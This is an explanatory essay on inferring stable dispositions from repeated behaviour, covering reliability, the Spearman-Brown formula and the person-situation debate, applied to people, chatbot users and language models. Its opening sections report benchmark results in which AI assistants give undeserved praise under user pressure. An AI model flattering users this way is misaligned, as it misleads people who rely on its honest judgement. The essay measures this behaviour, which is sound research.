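# Estimating stable dispositions of AI systems and their users from repeated behaviour

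## Dispositions, states and the arithmetic of averaging

A disposition, which psychologists also call a trait, is a lasting tendency that distinguishes one individual from another, such as honesty, curtness or caution. An observer sees only states, meaning how an individual behaves or feels at one moment, and these also depend on mood, circumstances and chance. Estimating a disposition therefore means inferring it from a record of particular acts. Psychologists have done this with people for more than a century. Researchers can now do the same with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and with the people who use them, because both leave long records of their behaviour.

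Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan, presses for approval, and gets undeserved praise. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, and someone who reads the transcript may conclude that the model is generally sycophantic. Results in *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a single conversation is weak evidence for that conclusion. In the paper's benchmark, an assistant has ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who repeats requests and pushes back, and a separate language model judges whether the assistant gave way. When the researchers ran 100 of these scenarios repeatedly with three assistants, only 49–62% of the scenarios produced the same verdict every time. But the assistants' overall fail rates on sycophancy varied by just 3–5 percentage points between runs, and their ranking never changed.

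A single act is weak evidence about a model's disposition, and it gets weaker the more alike the candidate models are. On the 390 scenarios that target sycophancy, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64.4% of the time and Grok 4.6 failed 26.2%. If a reader knows that a failed transcript came from one of these two models and starts with even odds, the failure raises the probability that it came from Gemini to 71% (.644 divided by the sum of .644 and .262). If the choice is between Gemini and GLM 5.3, which failed 55.1% of the time, the same failure raises the probability only to 54%.

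Repeated observations can differ in occasion and in situation. An occasion is one point in time at which someone observes behaviour. A situation is the kind of circumstance in which behaviour occurs, such as a type of task, request or community. Running the same scenario again gives a new occasion in the same situation. Temporal stability is the correlation between the same behaviour in the same situation on different occasions. Cross-situational consistency is the correlation between behaviours that express the same disposition in different situations.

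An individual can have high temporal stability but little cross-situational consistency. *Consistency Within and Across Situations*, a chapter on psychological measurement, gives the example of people who score low on a test of honesty. They may behave dishonestly in classrooms and stores but as honestly as anyone else in religious settings. Each of these habits could persist for years. The sycophancy results show something similar. When Pulipaka and colleagues added an instruction to prioritize accuracy, Gemini's fail rate dropped from 64.4%, the highest of the eight models, to 7.4%, and Kimi K3 then had the highest rate at 22.3%. The order of the models held in reruns, which covered only three of the eight, but partly changed when the instructions changed.

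### The parts of an observation

A simple model splits every observation into three parts. If x is the score of individual i on occasion j, then

xᵢⱼ = tᵢ + sᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The stable level t has no index j because it stays the same from one occasion to the next. The state deviation s is how far the individual's actual behaviour on a given occasion lies above or below the stable level. The error e is how far the recorded score lies above or below the actual behaviour. For example, a user who is usually polite but types curtly on the day of a deadline has a low t for curtness and, on that day, a high s. If the software that rates the messages wrongly rates a terse technical question as rude, that mistake is part of e.

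Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for mental tests, models a score with only two terms, a true score plus error, so the deadline and the misread question would both count as error. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with students who flip a coin before stating their age, adding a year for heads and subtracting a year for tails. Every answer is off by a year, but the average of ten answers from the same student will be close to the true age. The chapter defines the true score as the value that the observed score would average out to over many trials.

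The arithmetic of averaging is simpler if we follow the older theory and combine s and e into a single unstable part, u. Separating them helps when an investigator wants to know why observations disagree. Two raters who read the same reply are looking at the same state, so any difference between their scores comes from error. The judge in the sycophancy benchmark made a fair amount of error. On a held-out test set, its agreement with human labels was .63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and on another set of transcripts the human raters agreed with one another at only .60. Some of the verdicts that flipped between runs may therefore have flipped because of the judge, not the assistant.

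The equation also gives a measure of how informative one observation is. If the stable level and the unstable part are unrelated, the variance of scores across a group is simply the variance of t plus the variance of u. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in single observations that lies between individuals:

ICC = Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(u))

An ICC of .20 means that a fifth of the variance in single observations reflects lasting differences between individuals and the rest reflects momentary fluctuation. The ICC is also a correlation. Two observations of the same individual share only t, so if an investigator observes a whole group twice, the two sets of scores should correlate at .20. Reliability is the same ratio applied to any score, including an average of many observations, and gives the share of the score's variance that reflects lasting differences between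 individuals.

What counts as an individual depends on the research question, so readers of AI research need to check this in each study. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, calculated ICCs for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They ran most agents 64 times on each question. For an agent built on GPT-4o and working on the hardest level of a benchmark called GAIA, the ICC was .304, so about 70% of the variance was between repeated attempts at the same question. For an agent built on GPT-5, it was .629. But the individuals in this study are the questions, and each ICC is for a single agent. The ICCs therefore show how consistently an agent succeeds on some questions and fails on others, not whether one agent differs reliably from another.

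An ICC also depends on how much the members of a group differ. If they all have nearly the same stable level, Var(t) is close to zero and so is the ICC, however steady each member is. A low ICC can therefore mean that individuals are erratic or just that they are similar to each other. Mustahsan and colleagues similarly warn that a low ICC may come from a set of tasks that vary too little in difficulty.

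In *Multicultural Spyfall* (2026), the individuals are models, and the differences between them are large. Language models played a game in which the players try to work out which of them is the spy, and the researchers ran the same 598 games three times. The exact winner was the same in all three runs for only 62% of the games. The models' win rates over a whole run were far steadier, with ICCs of .93 when they played the spy and .98 when they did not. The researchers also rated each model from its wins and losses, much as chess players are rated, and these ratings had a standard deviation of 161 points between models and 25 points between runs. Squaring these figures gives a between-model variance of about 25,900 out of a total of about 26,500, or .98, which is close to the .97 that the study reports for the stability of the ratings. These coefficients are much higher than the agreement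 between individual games would suggest because each observation behind them is a run of several hundred games.

### Why averages are steadier than single acts

Aggregation means combining many observations of one individual into a single score, usually a mean. When k observations of the same individual are added up, the stable level t enters the sum k times with the same value, so dividing by k gives back t. Averaging therefore leaves the variance of the stable level across the group unchanged at Var(t).

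The unstable part behaves differently. When quantities are independent, so that knowing one is no help in guessing another, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. The k deviations together have a variance of k × Var(u). Dividing a quantity by k divides its variance by k squared, and so the unstable part of the mean has a variance of

k × Var(u) / k² = Var(u) / k

High and low deviations partly cancel when answers are averaged. In the example of the coin and the students' ages, each flip contributes a variance of 1, so the unstable part of the average of ten answers has a variance of one tenth, and the average typically misses the true age by about a third of a year. This reduction depends on the deviations being independent. If two deviations were always identical, their sum would have four times the variance of either one. Averaging them would divide that variance by four,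 returning it to its original value, so the second observation would add no information.

The reliability of the mean follows directly:

reliability of the mean = Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(u)/k)

It is easier to use this if the total variance of a single observation is set at 1. Then Var(t) equals the single-observation reliability r, and Var(u) equals 1 − r. Substituting these values and multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by k gives

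reliability of the mean = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, named after two British psychologists. According to Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, they apparently arrived at it independently and published it in adjacent articles of the same journal (Spearman, 1910, *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data*; Brown, 1910).

Suppose one conversation has a reliability of .20 as a measure of how curt a user generally is. The table shows how reliability changes as we average over more conversations.

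| Conversations averaged | Variance from the stable level | Variance from the unstable part | Reliability of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .80 | .20 |
| 5 | .20 | .16 | .56 |
| 10 | .20 | .08 | .71 |
| 20 | .20 | .04 | .83 |
| 50 | .20 | .016 | .93 |

Most of the gain in reliability comes early. Going from one conversation to five adds .36, while going from twenty to fifty adds less than .10. With five conversations, the unstable part of a user's average still has a standard deviation of .40, compared with .45 for the stable differences between users. If two users' averages differ by a typical amount, the user with the higher average may well have the lower lasting tendency.

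The formula can also be solved for the number of observations an investigator needs. Reaching a reliability of .80 takes 16 conversations if a single conversation has a reliability of .20, and 76 if it has a reliability of .05. Behaviour that seems almost random from day to day can in principle yield a dependable average, but only from a much longer record, and no record is long enough if r is exactly zero.

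### Estimating reliability from a record

Nobody knows Var(t) in advance, so investigators have to estimate reliability from the observations themselves. The split-half method divides each individual's record into two halves, averages each half separately, and correlates the two sets of averages across the group. If each of several hundred users has twenty conversations on record, an investigator might put the odd-numbered conversations in one half and the even-numbered ones in the other. The resulting correlation is the reliability of a ten-conversation average. To get the reliability of all twenty, the investigator applies the Spearman-Brown formula with k = 2:

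reliability of the whole = 2r / (1 + r)

In the running example, the halves should correlate at .71, and the formula raises this to .83, the table's value for twenty conversations. Brown, who tested groups of London schoolchildren aged 11 to 12, used the formula in this way to convert correlations of .60, .65 and .75 into reliabilities of .75, .79 and .86.

Twenty conversations can be split into two sets of ten in 92,378 ways, and each gives a somewhat different correlation between the halves. Traub describes how this problem led two psychologists, Kuder and Richardson, to publish formulas in 1937 that produce one estimate from all the items of a test. Revelle and Condon, in *Reliability from α to ω*, list separate coefficients for the worst, average and best possible splits. The choice of split can also change what the correlation measures. Splitting odd from even conversations mixes early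 and late behaviour in both halves. Splitting the first ten from the last ten will give a lower correlation if some users have changed and others have not, so it is the more demanding test of whether a tendency lasts.

Unreliable scores have another effect, which is to hide relationships. If two dispositions go together, noise in the measurement of either one makes the observed correlation smaller than the real one. Spearman pointed this out in 1904 and proposed a correction for attenuation, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

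corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose curtness, averaged over five conversations with a reliability of .56, correlates at .30 with friends' ratings of the same users' irritability, which have a reliability of .80. To correct for unreliability, we divide .30 by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which is about .67, and get .45. With the same underlying relationship, an investigator would expect to observe a correlation of .18 with one conversation per user and .39 with fifty. A weak correlation between a single act and another measure is therefore poor evidence that the underlying dispositions are unrelated.

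The correction caused a quarrel as soon as it appeared. The statistician Karl Pearson had found that pairs of brothers correlate at about .5 on both mental and physical characteristics. Spearman, using reliabilities from his own work, corrected the figure for mental ability to .8. Pearson replied in print that the formula was clearly wrong because it could produce correlations above 1, which are impossible. According to Traub, Spearman answered that sampling error could produce such values and that investigators should set them to 1. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it also shows that the method is weak in small samples, where a low and badly estimated reliability can greatly inflate a corrected correlation. The correction also only estimates how strongly two dispositions are related in a group, so the estimate for each individual remains as noisy as before.

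### When the arithmetic holds

All of these results rest on assumptions, and the one that caused the most argument at the time is that the deviations are independent. Spearman stated this assumption openly and conceded that it is not obvious in advance. Brown challenged it, arguing that errors of measurement in psychology are not really accidental, and in 1913 he published results that he believed proved the point. According to Traub, Spearman replied that a person might indeed be ill while taking two tests, which would link the errors on both, and that the investigator should then design a better experiment. In a record of conversations, ten curt messages from one bad afternoon share a mood, so averaging them does little to remove its effect. A model's replies within a single chat are also not independent, because each reply becomes part of the text that the model responds to next.

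Averaging also works only if the underlying level stays constant throughout the record. If a user becomes more patient over a year, or a company replaces the model behind its chatbot, the mean of the whole record may not match the level in any part of it. More observations also don't remove a bias that always runs in the same direction, such as a judge's habit of reading brevity as rudeness.

Finally, the observations have to represent the situations that the investigator cares about. *SyPS* (2026) measured sycophancy in several models under different wordings of the same prompts. On one of its datasets, several models' scores changed a great deal between prompts that sought validation or hedged and prompts that warned against sycophancy. On another, which used open-ended questions, scores stayed high under most wordings. On the first dataset, the average of a thousand replies to a single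 wording would be very reliable, but it would only measure how the model responds to that wording. In the equation, t includes whatever is constant across the observations, including the effect of a situation that never varies. Investigators can deal with this by sampling over several situations, wordings and raters as well as over time.

Psychologists disagree about what to combine when estimating a disposition from repeated behaviour. Some hold that an average over enough occasions and situations reveals a stable disposition. Others argue that such an average erases the pattern across situations, which they take to be what is stable about an individual. A third group keeps the average but treats it as the centre of a distribution of states, and regards the whole distribution as the disposition.

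## The view that enough observations reveal a stable disposition

Psychologists who hold this view argue that lasting differences between people have a small effect on each act, and that this effect becomes visible in a long enough record. Some of their best evidence comes from a study whose researchers drew the opposite conclusion.

### Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren

In the 1920s, the American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave 33 behavioural tests of honesty, altruism and self-control to about 11,000 schoolchildren and collected more than 170,000 observations. To test honesty, they unobtrusively gave the children chances to cheat, lie and steal. They also varied the setting, so children had chances to steal money at a party, during play and in a classroom. If honesty is a general disposition, children who resist one of these temptations should tend to resist the others.

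In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hartshorne and May found that children's results on different tests of dishonesty correlated only slightly, at about .20 on average. If half the children cheat on each of two tests, a correlation of .20 means that 60% of those who cheat on the first also cheat on the second, compared with 40% of the rest. Krahe, in *Situation cognition and coherence in personality*, gives the range of average correlations between the measures as −.003 to .312, so even the highest accounts for less than a tenth of the variance. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is specific to situations. On their account, anyone predicting whether a child will cheat should ask whether the situation encourages it.

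Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley (1983), in *Behavioral Development and Construct Validity*, re-examined these results by combining tests. The five altruism tests together correlated at .61 with the children's reputation for altruism. One battery of cheating tests correlated at .52 with another battery.

These figures are compatible with the original .20. If single tests correlate at .20, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a correlation of .50 between two batteries of four tests and .56 between two batteries of five. Combining tests also raises the correlation with reputation. The sum of five standardized scores that correlate at .20 has a variance of 5 + 20 × .20 = 9, and so a standard deviation of 3. Its correlation with reputation is therefore five-thirds of the correlation for a typical single test, which was about .37.

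The two sides disagree about which number matters. The .20 is the relevant figure for predicting whether a particular child will take a coin at a party, and Hartshorne and May were right that such predictions would be weak. The correlation between batteries is fairly high, and it is more relevant to finding out which children are generally more honest.

The correlation with reputation is especially useful because it connects the tests to what other people had seen of the children. Reputation alone would be weaker evidence because, as Krahe explains in *Personality and Social Psychology*, some psychologists think traits are categories in the observer's mind that make other people's behaviour seem more consistent than it is. On that view, observers' ratings count for little unless they agree with some other kind of evidence. Here they agree substantially with the behavioural tests, with a correlation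 of .61.

The psychologist Gordon Allport, who believed in traits, had already objected in 1937 that Hartshorne and May had decided for themselves that lying and stealing belong to the same trait. Krahe gives the example of a child who might lie to escape punishment but has no reason to steal from a classmate because she gets plenty of pocket money. If she regularly behaves this way, it would be odd to call her inconsistent. Combining the tests doesn't answer Allport's objection, because a battery also assumes that the investigator has grouped the acts correctly.

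### Mischel's challenge and Epstein's answer

Walter Mischel revived the dispute in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He reviewed research on many personality characteristics and found that correlations between single behaviours rarely exceed .30. He concluded that there was very little evidence that people behave consistently, except in some areas of intellectual functioning. Psychologists who explained behaviour mostly by the situation went further and treated differences between people in the same situation as mainly measurement error. The defenders of traits had no good reply for a decade. Seymour Epstein, one of those defenders, complained that their side mostly speculated that researchers might have found stability with different studies.

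In *The Stability of Behavior* (1979), Epstein argued that the dispute had come from measuring behaviour only once. To show this, he had people keep daily records and calculated split-half correlations for samples of 2 to about 28 days. The comparisons therefore ranged from one day against another to one average of about 14 days against another.

The correlations rose as the samples grew. Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, credit Epstein with showing impressive reliability from only 12 to 14 days of observation. This is about what the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. If two single days correlate at .30, the upper end of Mischel's range, then two averages of seven days should correlate at .75 and two averages of fourteen days at .86. Mischel's .30 limit on predicting one act from another therefore doesn't apply to predicting averages.

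Epstein's explanation also fits a contrast between two older studies. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, point out that Dudycha found little consistency in punctuality in 1936 when he measured single responses. Koretzky and colleagues had independent raters judge delinquents in 1978, and found correlations across situations of .42 for apathetic behaviour and .52 for angry or defiant behaviour. These ratings were already averages, because the raters had seen each person on many occasions.

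Holders of this view also take the average to be what people usually mean by a trait. Epstein defined a trait as a general tendency to behave in a certain way over a sufficient sample of situations, which allows for many exceptions. The textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* makes the same point about everyday judgements. Someone who calls an acquaintance friendly is normally describing how that person acts over a long period, which is also what matters when choosing a roommate or an employee.

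Epstein was wary of questionnaires because people who describe themselves the same way twice may only be showing that their beliefs about themselves are consistent, which he called "a far cry from demonstrating that the behaviour itself is consistent." Recordings of daily life avoid this problem. Bollich et al. (2015) used the Electronically Activated Recorder, a device people carry that records snippets of sound from their day. They found stable differences between individuals in everyday moral behaviour, such as showing sympathy or gratitude. These differences were about as stable as differences in how often people used prepositions and articles, which few people adjust to make a good impression.

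### Six weeks of random reports

Critics objected that Epstein had shown stability over time but not consistency across situations. Diener and Larsen measured both in the same people. For six weeks, 42 University of Illinois students wore watches with alarms that went off at two random times each day. At each alarm, they rated their current feelings on 41 scales and noted what they were doing. This gave 3,512 reports, about 84 per student. The researchers calculated positive affect from four of the ratings, such as "happy" and "joyful", and negative affect from five, such as "frustrated" and "depressed".

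Students' average moods were very stable. The averages for the first three weeks correlated with those for the second three weeks at .79 for positive affect and .81 for negative affect. Some of this stability could have come from students who habitually chose high or low numbers or wanted to look good, but adjusting for measures of both tendencies lowered the correlations only to .76 and .77.

Single reports were much less stable, although it is hard to say by how much. Diener and Larsen estimated that they would correlate at .48 for positive affect and .39 for negative affect. They corrected the three-week correlations for attenuation, which raised them to .95 and .93, and then applied the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse. The correction is doubtful here because it treats disagreement between a student's odd and even days as measurement error, when much of it may be real change in mood.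 Diener and Larsen acknowledged that they could not fully separate the two. Without the correction, and with about 42 reports in each half, the formula gives correlations of only .08 and .09. These lower figures are still compatible with Epstein's argument, since the average of 42 such reports has a stability of about .80.

To measure consistency across situations, Diener and Larsen compared each student's averages when socializing and when alone, at work and at recreation, and in novel and typical circumstances. The table gives the correlations for five of the responses. The researchers applied the correction for unreliability only to the single-report estimates in the last column, so these may also be too high.

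| Response | Averages, first three weeks with second three | Averages, across pairs of situations | Single reports, across pairs of situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | .87 | .92 to .97 | .44 to .70 |
| Negative affect | .81 | .70 to .80 | .13 to .19 |
| Positive affect | .79 | .58 to .70 | .08 to .11 |
| Physical activity | .58 | .11 to .58 | .01 to .08 |
| Sociability | .34 | .01 to .15 | .00 to .01 |

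The results for mood are good evidence for the view. Students who were happier than others in company also tended to be happier than others when alone, although a single report from each situation would hardly have shown this. Averaging reports made much less difference for physical activity and almost none for sociability, which here means whether a student felt sociable or wanted to be alone.

The students' average sociability correlated at .96 between odd and even days over the whole six weeks, but at only .34 between the first three weeks and the second three. A shortage of data therefore does not explain the result for sociability. The students' relative positions had apparently shifted during the study, so the six-week average was a precise summary of those weeks but a poor guide to anything more lasting. Shryock, Condon and Weston raise the same question about averages of mood in *The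 stability of intraindividual means and standard deviations of affect*, which uses two studies with separate bursts of reports to test how the number of observations affects stability over one week and over one year.

Diener and Larsen also found that the responses that were most stable over time tended to be the most consistent across situations. Across 32 ratings, the correlation between stability and consistency was .81. Mischel had explained stability over time by the environment, since people keep behaving the same way while they are rewarded for it, and he thought they behave differently across situations because they notice that the rewards differ. Diener and Larsen replied that this could not explain such a strong correlation, and that some responses probably depend more on the person and others more on the surroundings. Their argument is plausible, but it is based on 42 students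 over six weeks, during which many of their surroundings presumably stayed the same.

A correlation between averages can be large just because the averages include more observations, so two studies that average over different numbers of occasions are hard to compare. A high correlation between averages also doesn't mean that personality has more influence on any single response. Explaining a student's mood on a particular Tuesday afternoon still requires knowing mostly about that afternoon.

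### Dispositions as summaries of acts

Epstein used averages to measure dispositions, and Buss and Craik used them to define what a disposition is. In their act-frequency account, "Mary is arrogant" means that Mary performed many arrogant acts over some period of observation, compared with what is normal. If an investigator watches two people for a week and counts more dominant acts by one, that person is the more dominant. The investigator can also expect the difference to continue, just as an insurer expects a driver with many past accidents to have more.

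Estimating a disposition from someone's acts requires a list of the acts that show it. Buss and Craik asked students to think of the most dominant people they knew and write down things those people had done that showed their dominance. They did the same for five other dispositions, including aloofness and agreeableness, and compiled 100 acts for each. Other people then rated how good an example each act was. Forbidding someone to leave the room was among the best examples of dominance, while walking ahead of everybody else was among the weakest.

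The ratings are themselves an example of aggregation. Pairs of judges agreed only weakly on average (.20) about which acts were good examples of dominance, but the combined ratings of all 79 judges had a reliability of .95. For agreeableness, average agreement was .12, and the combined ratings of 31 judges had a reliability of .77. A large panel can therefore produce a dependable list, but one investigator's list would depend heavily on who that investigator was.

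The account deliberately leaves the causes of behaviour unexplained. Buss and Craik compare dominance with the brittleness of glass, which is its tendency to shatter. The molecular structure of the glass explains why it shatters. Similarly, a dominant person may take charge after an accident, but if "dominant" just means that she often takes charge, it can't explain why she did so this time. The explanation has to come from something else, such as genes or social roles.

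This makes dispositions easier to study, because investigators can count acts without first agreeing on what produces them. However, a count is little help in predicting behaviour when circumstances change. If a manager gives many orders at work and then retires, we can't tell from how often she used to act dominantly whether she will be dominant at home. Allport's older theory, in which a trait is a hidden tendency that the right situation brings out, at least offers some basis for a prediction. But according to Krahe, trait psychologists largely neglected to work out which situations bring out which traits.

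A count can also miss a disposition altogether. Krahe observes that people may hide jealousy or greed for fear of what others will think, or may rarely meet a situation in which the trait would show. Buss and Craik reduce this problem by including many different acts for each disposition, so that a person who never shows dominance in one way can still show it in another. But someone who hides every sign of jealousy will still have the same count as someone who is never jealous.

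People also don't give every act the same weight when they judge character. Krahe describes Rorer and Widiger's (1983) point that attacking a police officer at a rally may be enough for someone to be called "violent", while any number of peaceful days would not show that a person is non-violent. Rothbart and Park (1986) studied 150 trait words and found that favourable traits such as honesty take more instances to confirm and fewer to disconfirm than unfavourable ones such as cruelty. Someone who returns ninety-nine wallets and keeps one is honest 99% of the time, but many people would hesitate to call that person honest. Whether they are right depends on the aim, because a frequency is better suited to predicting what the person will do with the next wallet than to judging their character.

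### Epstein's warning about aggregation

In a 1980 sequel to his study, Epstein recommended averaging over situations, judges, behaviours and people as well as occasions, because behaviour is often so specific to its situation that results from a single setting may not hold anywhere else. But he warned that inappropriate aggregation can lose information and even make a measure less reliable and less valid.

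Adding data can make a score less reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula rules this out, but it applies only when every observation reflects the disposition equally well. Suppose that half the variance in one measure of curtness reflects lasting differences between people, so its reliability is .50. If it is averaged with a second measure that has the same variance but is pure noise, the average has half the variance of the first measure but only a quarter of the variance from lasting differences, so its reliability is .25. Validity can fall too. If the first measure correlates at .50 with friends' ratings of curtness and the second is unrelated to them, the average correlates with the ratings at only .35.

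Epstein also wrote that researchers too often assume that correlations from groups apply to processes within individuals. A group can show a stability of .80 even if some members are very steady and others change a great deal. Diener and Larsen found signs of this in their own data. Students whose average responses differed most between one pair of situations also tended to differ most between the other pairs, so an overall average probably described some students better than others.

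A single score for a battery of tests like those Rushton and colleagues used can hide differences between children. If one child cheats whenever she can but never steals, and another steals whenever he can but never cheats, they will get the same honesty score from a battery with equal numbers of cheating and stealing tests. A teacher choosing one of them to look after the class's money would do better to look at the separate tests.

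## The view that the pattern across situations is what is stable

One child may cheat but never steal, and another may steal but never cheat, without either being erratic. The psychologists Walter Mischel, Philip Peake and Yuichi Shoda thought that many people are like these children. They accepted that people differ in their averages, but argued that the most distinctive thing about an individual is often an if-then profile, a stable pattern in how behaviour varies between situations, which is lost when behaviour is averaged over them.

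### The Carleton College study

Epstein had argued that behaviour looks inconsistent because investigators observe it too few times. Mischel and Peake tested this in *Beyond Déjà Vu in the Search for Cross-Situational Consistency* (*Psychological Review*, 1982). They studied 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota, using 19 measures of conscientiousness with 2 to 12 observations each, in settings that included classrooms, dormitories and the library. Undergraduates at the college had supplied the behaviours in advance, which partly meets Allport's objection that investigators group acts according to their own idea of a trait.

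As Epstein said it would, averaging over occasions increased stability within measures. Mean temporal stability rose from .29 for single observations to .65 for averages, but mean cross-situational consistency rose only from .08 to .13. A student's record on one measure predicted the same measure at other times in the semester well, but predicted the other 18 measures poorly.

Subtracting consistency from stability gives a rough estimate of the variance that is lasting but specific to one measure. This works because two observations on the same measure share both general conscientiousness and anything lasting that is specific to that measure, while two different measures share only general conscientiousness.

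| Carleton measures | General conscientiousness | Lasting but specific to one measure | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single observations | .08 | .21 | .71 |
| Averages over occasions | .13 | .52 | .35 |

In the averages, the lasting differences specific to one measure are four times as large as the general ones. More observations of the same behaviours would do little to change this. Dividing the .13 by .65 to correct for unreliability gives .20, so even perfectly reliable measures would correlate only weakly. The same correction applied to single observations gives .28. Neither figure is precise, because there were only 63 students.

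### What a composite can predict

Mischel and Peake accepted averaging over occasions but objected to averaging over situations, which they thought bypassed the question. The dispute was about whether a student who is conscientious in class is also conscientious in the dormitory. A composite of classroom and dormitory scores can't settle that, because it no longer distinguishes between the two places.

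A highly reliable composite doesn't settle the question either. Mischel and Shoda (1995) point out in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* that two composites can correlate very highly as long as the single measures correlate above zero on average and there are enough of them.

Both sides can accept the arithmetic for the Carleton data. With 19 measures and an average correlation of .13, the Spearman-Brown formula gives

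reliability of the composite = (19 × .13) / (1 + 18 × .13) = 2.47 / 3.34 = .74

We can also work out how well the composite would predict one further measure of the same kind. If all the scores are standardized and the new measure correlates at .13 with each of the 19, its covariance with their sum is 19 × .13 = 2.47. The sum has a variance of 19 + 19 × 18 × .13 = 63.46, and so a standard deviation of 7.97. The correlation is therefore

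correlation with a further measure = 2.47 / 7.97 = .31

If scores follow a bell curve, a student in the top half on this composite has a 77% chance of being in the top half on another composite of 19 similar measures, but only a 60% chance on a single further measure. Making the composite longer would hardly improve the prediction for a single measure, since even an infinitely long composite would correlate only .36 with it, the square root of .13.

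The student's own record on that measure is a much better predictor. Two averages of the same behaviour correlated at .65, which on the same assumption gives a 73% chance. For a librarian predicting whether a student will return books on time, the best evidence is whether the student has done so before, though the composite is more useful to someone choosing a housemate.

### Replies to Mischel and Peake

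Epstein replied the following year in *The stability of confusion* (1983). He defined a trait as a general tendency. By that definition, the Carleton students did differ in conscientiousness, and the weak correlations between particular measures don't show otherwise. He is right about this, but his defence gives up predicting what a student will do in a particular situation. Krahe notes that Epstein wrote elsewhere that studying individuals and comparing people are "solutions to different problems", which describes much of this dispute fairly.

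Krahe reports that two reanalyses of the Carleton data, by Conley (1984) and by Paunonen and Jackson (1985), found substantially higher consistency than Mischel and Peake had. Krahe concludes that averaging can improve the evidence for consistency as well as for stability. This counts against Mischel and Peake's claim that averaging does little for consistency, but it matters less for predicting a particular behaviour. If the average correlation between measures were .26, twice the original figure, the composite would have a reliability of .87. It would still correlate at only .48 with a further measure, leaving more than three-quarters of that measure's variance unexplained.

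Averaging also helps more for some dispositions than for others. Moskowitz (1982) recorded children's behaviour for eight weeks, counting five kinds of act that show dominance and five that show dependency. For dominance, four kinds of act combined predicted the remaining kind better than any one of them did alone. The acts of dependency had little in common even after she combined them. Likewise, Diener and Larsen's students were consistent in mood but not in sociability.

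Monson and colleagues (1982) suspected that composites predict well merely because a composite of many acts is more likely to include at least one that the trait predicts well. They showed that once a set of acts contained one of these, adding more acts did not raise the correlation with the trait. They concluded that psychologists should find out when a trait predicts behaviour instead of relying on averages. For example, they found that introversion predicted behaviour better when the situation put little pressure on people to act in an introverted or extroverted way.

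### Equal averages and opposite profiles

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, use the same chatbot every day for six weeks, and an investigator rates how curt they are in four situations. Each rating is relative to other users in the same situation, so 0 is average for that situation and 1 is one standard deviation curter than average.

| What the chatbot does | Ana, weeks 1–3 | Ana, weeks 4–6 | Ben, weeks 1–3 | Ben, weeks 4–6 |
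|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a wrong answer | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Refuses a request | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Asks for more detail | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Makes small talk | −0.7 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

On average, Ana and Ben are equally curt, and both are slightly curter than most users. The averages don't show that Ana is curt when the chatbot fails her and Ben is curt when it wastes his time. These habits last. Ana's four scores from the first three weeks correlate at .94 with her scores from the last three, and the same correlation for Ben is .92. Psychologists call this correlation profile stability. Ana's profile in the first three weeks correlates with Ben's at −.98.

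Comparing each user with others in the same situation is essential because most people are probably curter after a wrong answer than during small talk. Without this adjustment, nearly everyone would have a similar and very stable profile. The adjustment removes what users have in common, and the correlation is unaffected by each user's overall level, so profile stability measures only whether an individual's departures from that level recur.

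Mischel and Shoda compare the two kinds of information to climate and weather. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but meteorologists who studied only averages would learn little about what makes the weather change, and would give up on forecasting it.

### The summer camp observations

The best-known evidence for if-then profiles comes from a residential summer camp, where Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright studied children aged 7 to 13. Observers watched the children unobtrusively for six weeks and recorded an average of 167 hours of behaviour per child.

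Earlier investigators, including Hartshorne and May, had usually defined situations by place and activity, such as an arithmetic test or a playground. The camp researchers wanted situations that mattered to the children and would recur in many places. They therefore asked children and staff to describe particular children, and noted the conditions attached to the descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". These conditions differed mainly in whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child. The researchers used these two distinctions to choose five situations. Three were unpleasant: another child teased, provoked or threatened the child; an adult warned the child; and an adult excluded the child from the group's activity for a while. Two were pleasant: another child approached the child in a friendly way, and an adult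 praised the child.

They scored each child relative to the others in the same situation, as in the example of Ana and Ben, and compared profiles from two separate sets of encounters. The table gives the average profile stability. It has no five-situation figure for physical aggression because children were almost never physically aggressive after praise.

| Behaviour | All five situations | Three unpleasant situations |
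|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Physical aggression | – | .32 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 |

If departures from a child's overall level were only noise, these figures should average zero. All four in the first column differ significantly from zero, but in the second column those for whining and prosocial talk do not. The results for aggression and compliance are the most informative, because they show that children reacted in distinctive ways even to different kinds of unpleasant encounters.

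Two of the children Mischel and Shoda describe had nearly opposite profiles. Child 9's verbal aggression was more than two standard deviations above average when an adult gave a warning, but below average when another child made a friendly approach. Child 28 was most aggressive after friendly approaches and not especially aggressive after warnings. Profile stability was .89 for Child 9 and .49 for Child 28, both at or above the average stability for verbal aggression.

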